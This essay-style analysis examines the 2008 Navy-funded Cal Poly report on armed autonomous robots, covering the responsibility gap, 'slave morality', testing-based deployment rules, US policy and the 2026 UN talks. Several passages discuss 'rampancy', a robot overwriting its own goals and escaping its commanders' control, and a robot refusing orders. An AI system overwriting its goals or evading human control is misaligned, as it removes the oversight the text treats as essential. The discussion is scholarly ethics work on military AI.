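- **The commander** is the military's preferred answer, and it works for artillery, because an officer who orders a bombardment accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thought the comparison might hold for a robot that was merely unreliable. But if it really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for decisions that the order to deploy did not determine.
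- **The machine** could be punished only if it could suffer, and in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it proved innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose.

Sparrow compared these robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to bear full responsibility. He concluded that using such robots is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

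### "Slave morality" and the commander's choice of tool

Lin and colleagues proposed that a robot should have what they called a "slave morality". It could choose how to pursue its goals and learn better ways to achieve them, but it could not choose or rewrite the goals. Part of its program would change with experience, while the part containing the laws of war and the rules of engagement would stay fixed.

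On this view the robot is a tool, and the commander answers for choosing to use it. If a faulty program or a manufacturing defect caused the crime and the commander didn't know about it, the programmer or manufacturer answers instead. The report also addresses a likely comparison with Nazi soldiers who said they were only following orders. It argues that those soldiers could have disobeyed, but a properly programmed robot could do so only by mistake.

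The answer depends on the robot's goals staying fixed. The report used "rampancy" to mean a machine overwriting its own programming, or at least its most basic goals. Its authors thought a rampant robot would be extremely dangerous and would take over moral responsibility from its commander, so they wanted designers to prevent rampancy at all costs. Nobody could yet build a robot that chose its own ends, and they recommended not trying. Later in the report, they admitted that international bans of this kind are notoriously hard to enforce.

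The report also discussed how existing law might apply. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a known danger or failing to take proper care over a foreseeable one, and courts can divide responsibility for a single accident. If a robot did damage because of a poor recognition program, a bad camera and careless instructions, each contributor might bear a share. But it is hard to decide what anyone could have foreseen about a machine that learns. They thought the law might eventually treat robots as quasi-agents, with some but not all of the legal standing of persons, as it already treats children. They found punishment harder to imagine. A court can fine a corporation because corporations exist to make money, but robots have no comparable interest to threaten. Destroying a dangerous robot would prevent further harm, but it would not punish the robot.

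### The house with children inside

In one example in the Navy report, a commander orders a robot to attack a house known to shelter insurgents. The robot's sensors, which can see through walls, detect many children inside. It is programmed to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. Lin and colleagues asked whether the robot or the commander should prevail, and who would be responsible for what happened next. They also worried that allowing robots to refuse orders might lead human soldiers to refuse more often.

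The authors wrote that a robot with a slave morality "literally could not disobey orders intentionally", but in their chapter on the laws of war they counted it as a major advantage that robots would refuse unlawful orders. Both claims can be true only if the legal limits rank above orders. The authors probably intended this, since they described the robot as following orders within the limits of its programming. In that case, its obedience is not absolute, and the commander doesn't fully control what it does.

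The missing number makes this worse. Suppose the engineers allow an attack as long as expected civilian deaths don't exceed combatant deaths. If the robot estimates that an attack would kill five insurgents and eight children in the house, it refuses. If it had counted four children, it would have attacked. With a limit of two civilians per combatant, it would attack in both cases. Whoever chose the ratio has largely decided whether the robot attacks the house, without knowing that the house exists. The commander didn't choose the ratio, and the report's exception for faulty programming doesn't apply, because the program worked as intended.

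If the robot refuses and the insurgents later kill several soldiers, it would be strange to blame the commander, who ordered the attack. An override would make the blame clearer, since an officer who learns about the children and insists on attacking is plainly responsible for their deaths. But the officer could then force the robot to carry out an unlawful order, so the robot's legal limits would no longer be fixed.

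When Bekey gave the same example in his 2010 interview, he said the conflicting instructions would most likely lock up a computer of the time and leave the robot frozen in place. The children would be spared, at least for the moment, without the robot making any moral or legal judgement.

The robot should probably stop, report the children and wait for a decision. The officer then knows what the robot has detected and answers for the choice. This sacrifices some speed and independence, which are among the main reasons for building such robots. Sparrow expected armies to stop requiring human approval eventually, because battles were getting faster and an enemy could attack the communication links.

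The slave morality answers part of Sparrow's objection. The aircraft in his example bombs prisoners for reasons of its own, and a robot whose legal limits held would not do that. The objection still applies to a robot that misjudges a situation or finds a harmful means to a permitted goal. The Navy report shows that such a robot isn't to blame, but Sparrow had already said so, and the report still has to show that blaming the commander is fair.

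The artillery comparison helps Lin and colleagues because a commander who may not control where each shell lands still controls how much risk to take, and can fairly answer for that. The comparison works if the commander has a reasonable idea of the risk. In their first chapter, however, they doubted that anyone could predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot would learn, since designers who could do so would simply program it in. They also recognised a "first-generation problem", meaning that a new weapon's errors may become known only after they have killed someone. A commander using the first robots may therefore be answering for a risk that nobody has measured.

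### Later replies

Philosophers now usually call Sparrow's problem the responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Oimann (2023) sorted writers in the debate by their views on whether the gap exists, whether it is a new moral problem, and whether anyone can solve it.

Some deny that there is a gap. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. This is close to the Navy report's answer and has the same weakness, because a person can be responsible for a decision without being to blame for a result nobody could have foreseen.

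Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, dealt with unpredictability more directly. He argued that commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, so they may not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances. If they do, they are culpable for ignoring their duty to minimise harm. This is the most convincing repair to the report's position, because it makes unpredictability a reason to blame the commander rather than an excuse. Accepting it also means granting Sparrow a good deal, since the robots he worried about most would have to stay out of war.

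A person who is morally to blame may not be convicted. Command responsibility, the legal doctrine that commanders can be liable for crimes they fail to prevent, goes back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by his troops. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) warns that when a machine behaves unpredictably, a serious violation can occur without any human meeting the threshold for criminal liability.

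In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggested another approach, in which a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. This removes much of the unfairness to the officer, who has agreed to it. It does less for the victims' relatives, who would learn whom to hold responsible but might never learn why the robot fired.

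In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, Hellström (2012) thought robots themselves might come to bear some blame. He expected people to hold robots more responsible as they became able to do and decide more on their own. In one study he cited, 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. If a robot changed its behaviour in response to praise and blame, he argued, punishing it might make sense. But he acknowledged that people's readiness to blame a machine doesn't justify blaming it, and a robot can learn from correction without the suffering that Sparrow considered essential to punishment.

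Hellström also suggested that society might share the responsibility, as it does for road deaths, which people accept as part of having traffic. The comparison is weak because most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it, whereas civilians in an enemy country face the dangers of war without benefiting and had no say in the decision. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) also proposes collective responsibility. It defends some restricted uses of self-learning weapons despite their unpredictability, but would prohibit weapons that operate without any human supervision.

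Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016), objecting mainly that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. This objection develops his earlier remark about vermin, and it would still apply if someone agreed to take the blame. A published response, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the same is true of widely accepted weapons. The response is somewhat persuasive, since a soldier hit by a long-range missile gets no more personal consideration than one hit by a robot.

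## The Navy report on when to deploy armed robots, and what happened afterwards

An army would have to decide when a robot soldier was safe enough to use, whatever morality engineers gave it. Lin and colleagues proposed that testing should first show that the robot's mistakes are no worse than a typical soldier's.

### Pressure to deploy

The authors feared that the armed forces would rush to deploy armed robots. Roadside bombs had caused over 40% of US casualties in Iraq since 2003, and by 2007 the US had reportedly sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had neutralised 10,000 bombs. In 2000, Congress had also set targets for one third of operational deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and one third of ground combat vehicles by 2015.

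The armed forces missed both targets. The Air Force's long-range bombers all still had crews in 2010, and so did the Army's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles in 2015. The targets also encouraged autonomy less than the Navy report suggests, because a remote-controlled vehicle would have counted as unmanned. The services could have met both targets without letting a machine choose whom to shoot.

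Accidents were the report's better reason for caution. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. In April 2008, reports emerged that the US had grounded several robots armed with machine guns in Iraq. According to early accounts, the robots had aimed at friendly soldiers without being told to. Later accounts denied this but admitted malfunctions during development. Both cases involve malfunctions, so they are evidence about reliability and not about how a working robot would judge a target.

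### Acceptable risk and the deployment rule

Lin and colleagues listed five factors that affect whether a risk is acceptable: whether the people exposed to it consented, whether they understood it, who they are, how serious the harm would be and how likely it is.

They soon set the first two aside. Soldiers have no general right to safety from their own side's weapons, they argued, and enemy soldiers have no right to know what is coming. Civilians haven't consented, but the laws of war only require armies to try to minimise the harm to them, not to tell them the exact risk. Explaining the danger to an enemy population, they thought, might even look like terrorism. This is the least convincing part of the framework. Armies already warn civilians before some attacks, and the laws of war require them to do so when circumstances permit. Even if armies had no legal duty to inform civilians, the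 lack of consent could still matter morally.

Once the question of consent is settled, the case for deployment depends on how much harm the robots would do to civilians, and how often. The report considers leaving that judgement to individual soldiers, but people differ too much in their tolerance for risk, and civilians would bear the consequences. It also considers asking what a reasonable, informed person would accept, but settles on an objective standard, which requires evidence or expert testimony.

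They conclude from this standard that an army may deploy autonomous robots as soon as extensive testing indicates that the robots' mistakes are, on average, no worse than those of the typical human soldier. The tests should begin in artificial surroundings with no people present and get harder in stages, with civilian contact possible only at the end. If the robots can't pass, deploying them may be immoral.

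A thousand robots could match soldiers' average error rate over a year and still kill many people in one afternoon. Soldiers make different mistakes at different times, but robots running the same program share its faults, so all of them could misread the same unfamiliar object. An enemy who discovered such a fault could also trigger it deliberately.

### The first-generation problem

The rule depends on finding a robot's errors before they kill anyone. Lin and colleagues admitted that, because of the first-generation problem, an army might "paradoxically need to use the first deaths to determine the level of risk". A switch to disable the robot remotely wouldn't prevent the first error, because the operator would use it only after something had gone wrong.

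The report presented staged testing as the solution in its chapter on risk, but the next chapter explained why such testing might fail. Battlefields are more complex and changeable than test sites, and a robot's program may contain millions of lines of code, so nobody can test every situation. Even after careful testing, users of ordinary software keep finding faults once it is released. Software companies can correct those faults later, but a fault in an armed robot may kill someone before it is corrected.

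The two chapters are partly compatible, because the rule allows the robot to make errors as long as soldiers make comparable ones. But the army still has to find out how often the robot errs, and a simple calculation shows how much testing that takes.

This illustration is not from the Navy report. Suppose a robot goes through *n* independent test encounters and never attacks the wrong person. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the *p* at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

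| Trials | Wrongful attacks | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | about 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | about 0.16% |

If 300 trials produce no errors, they support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Even the lower rate might not be good enough. If a hundred robots each made a hundred decisions about whether to fire, an error rate of 0.1% would mean about ten wrongful attacks. To apply the rule, the army would also need to know how often soldiers make such errors in the same encounters, and Lin and colleagues gave no figure.

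The bounds hold only for the program that was tested and for conditions like those in the tests. Three thousand trials without a failure on a desert range are very little evidence about how a robot will behave in a crowded market, and the program of a robot that keeps learning in the field gradually diverges from the one the testers examined. The deployment rule therefore suits a robot that stops learning before it is deployed, whereas the report's chapter on morality favoured one that learns good habits from experience.

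### Telling combatants from civilians

The report describes discrimination, the ability to tell legitimate targets from other people, as one of the most urgent problems. It cites several critics, including Sparrow and the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who thought this too difficult for a machine, particularly when insurgents pose as civilians. A robot must also recognise enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

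Lin and colleagues replied that soldiers find this difficult too. They imagined a robot entering a building known to harbour terrorists just as a girl chasing a ball runs towards the robot. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her, and they thought a robot might be less likely to because it feels no fear. But fear is only one cause of error. A calm soldier recognises a child with a ball at a glance, and Lin and colleagues assumed that the robot could too.

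The report suggested several ways to avoid the problem until the technology improved. An army could confine its robots to a "kill box", a zone of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. But some civilians are too old, ill or frightened to flee, and enemy soldiers can also surrender inside the box. The report also described such zones as a possible training ground for perfecting the machines. They could help prepare robots for fighting in similar zones, but a good record where nearly everyone is a valid target is weak evidence of how a robot would perform in a town full of civilians.

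John Canning, of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed that robots should target only weapons, not the people holding them. A person who refused to put down a rifle would risk injury when the robot disabled it. Sharkey objected that a robot might not be able to tell a weapon from a child's ice cream cone. The authors granted that the proposal only postpones the problem if he was right, but they thought it still added a layer of protection.

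They also suggested giving robots no means of defending themselves, so that the robots could hold their fire, or arming them at first with only non-lethal or less-lethal weapons. Starting with these weapons is the most promising of the four ideas because it also helps with the first-generation problem. The army could learn from errors in real conditions with far fewer deaths, although "less-lethal" weapons do sometimes kill.

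### Would robots make war easier to start?

Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow objected that robots would make political leaders more willing to go to war by reducing the number of their own soldiers who die. Lin and colleagues had three replies. Using robots doesn't change whether a war is just, because the war must still meet conditions such as being a last resort. The objection would also count against body armour and battlefield medicine, which nobody wants to give up. And an overwhelmingly powerful robot force might deter enemies from fighting.

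The first reply misses the point. The critics were predicting what leaders would do, and a leader who risks little by going to war may be less careful about whether it really is a last resort. The reply about armour is much better because it shows that making war safer for one's own side can't be wrong in itself, but it doesn't show that the effect is harmless. Armour saves some of the soldiers a government sends, while robots might let it send hardly any. A critic can see that as a serious drawback without wanting to go back to more dangerous ways of fighting.

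The authors supported the deterrence argument with the example of nuclear weapons. But those deter because using them would be catastrophic for both sides, and the worry about robots is that the side using them would lose very little. The authors gave a better answer in a later chapter, where they expected other countries to copy the robots, and outmatched enemies to turn to terrorism or to nuclear or biochemical weapons. If so, the side using robots would not keep its losses low for long, though its leaders might not realise this when they decided to start a war.

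### Ethicists as cover

Sharkey also warned that the military might use ethicists' work to justify going ahead without any real plan to reduce the risks. This was an awkward objection for a study funded by the Navy, and the authors deserve credit for including it. They answered that taking ethics seriously has practical benefits, that spending on robot ethics would show an organisation's commitment, and that anyone could see if it ignored the experts' advice. They conceded that people might notice too late to prevent the harm.

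Spending is a poor measure, because an organisation looking for cover would pay for ethics too. Outsiders also can't easily see whether the military follows advice, because much work on military robots is probably secret, as the authors wrote in their conclusions. A better sign would be a weapon that the Navy delayed or changed because of the ethicists' findings. No such case is known for this report. That doesn't prove that the Navy used the authors as cover, particularly since the authors published their criticisms openly, but it leaves Sharkey's objection largely unanswered.

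### A pause on research

Some critics of other technologies had called for research to stop until the possible catastrophes were addressed. Lin and colleagues thought most of the problems with robots were not imminent enough to justify stopping, and that ethicists could work alongside engineers. They also argued that a country that stopped alone would only handicap itself.

Their deployment rule is fairly cautious, since it places the burden of proof on the army that wants to use the robot. They differed from supporters of a pause mainly over whether research should continue in the meantime. One of their reasons has weakened since 2008, when they saw the need for such a pause as on "the distant horizon". By November 2026, alarm was growing over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, as Farge (2026) reported for Reuters in *States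 agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The argument about acting alone is as strong as before, and it favours an agreement between countries over a pause by one country.

### Reception and later work

When the Cal Poly group released the report on 2 February 2009, Lin said in the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's announcement that people were generally surprised by how large a role robots already played in the military. KurzweilAI reprinted much of the announcement the same day. Rough Type's blog post *The artificial morality of the robot warrior* mentioned that the Times of London had also covered the report. The post called the report's discussion of programming morality fascinating, quoted the report at length, and raised a question the report had left out, whether ethics can be separated from emotion. This is a good challenge to the claim that robots would behave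 better because they feel nothing, since pity sometimes stops soldiers from committing the crimes that fear and anger lead them to.

A reader replied and described a London meeting on the subject the previous February. The participants had concluded that deploying a robot might itself be a war crime unless the robot could follow the rules of engagement or everyone in range was a combatant. According to the reader, the conclusion shocked the officials responsible for buying weapons.

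MIT Press published the team's planned anthology in 2012 as *Robot Ethics*, edited by Lin, Abney and Bekey. Oxford University Press followed in 2017 with *Robot Ethics 2.0*, edited by Lin, Jenkins and Abney. Its subtitle, *From Autonomous Cars to Artificial Intelligence*, shows how far the group's interests had moved towards civilian machines. Both books collect essays by many writers, so they are poor evidence of whether the editors still held the Navy report's positions. Lin has continued to work on military questions. An undated profile by CETEP, an ethics centre in Prague, describes him as a senior investigator on a US Defense Department project to assess the risks of military AI.

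### What the US military now requires

The U.S. Department of Defense adopted a policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the policy doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Under the directive, designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapons, and systems must go through rigorous hardware and software checks. The directive also requires a senior review of some autonomous weapons before formal development and another before fielding.

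The directive resembles the Navy report's advice on testing, but no known document shows that the directive's drafters used the report. They did not need it, because the idea of a gradual introduction was already in the department's own plan for unmanned systems. Lin and colleagues took their phrase "crawl-walk-run" from that plan, which they criticised for never mentioning ethics.

The Navy report and the directive differ on human control. The report took the view that keeping a person involved in each decision would soon make robots seriously less effective, and might worsen their assessment of risk. It suggested that a well-tested recognition program could replace the human eyes that the rules of engagement generally require on a target. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, a flexible term with no fixed level for every case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense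 Primer* explains. The difference is therefore smaller than it sounds, because a weapon might comply with the directive without a person approving each shot.

These requirements may soon loosen. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego said the update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or restricted human judgement.

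In the earlier illustration, if shorter testing cut the number of error-free trials from 3,000 to 300, testers could rule out only error rates above 1%, rather than above 0.1%. They might make up the difference with simulated trials, but those are the most likely to leave out what makes a battlefield confusing.

Congress may move the other way. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft also refers to commanders' "ultimate human responsibility", which is close to the Navy report's view that the commander answers for the robot. Any such law would need a clear definition of "autonomous weapons", but Tan (2026) warned in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that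 people still don't agree on what the term means.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The 2008 report raised concerns about deadline pressure, which now comes from the White House and the Pentagon.

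### The UN talks

Lin and colleagues thought the spread of military robots would probably require new treaties and changes to the laws of war. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, but still have no binding rules specific to these weapons. Farge reported that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules at the latest conference, in Geneva in November 2026. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed. The meeting ended on 21 November with a promise to develop new rules within two years, but did not settle whether they would be binding.

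*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text overnight. At about two in the morning, they were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty and regarded the result as a failure, while the Swiss chair called it a significant achievement for disarmament. The convention works by consensus, so any member can still block binding rules in 2028, and some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside it.
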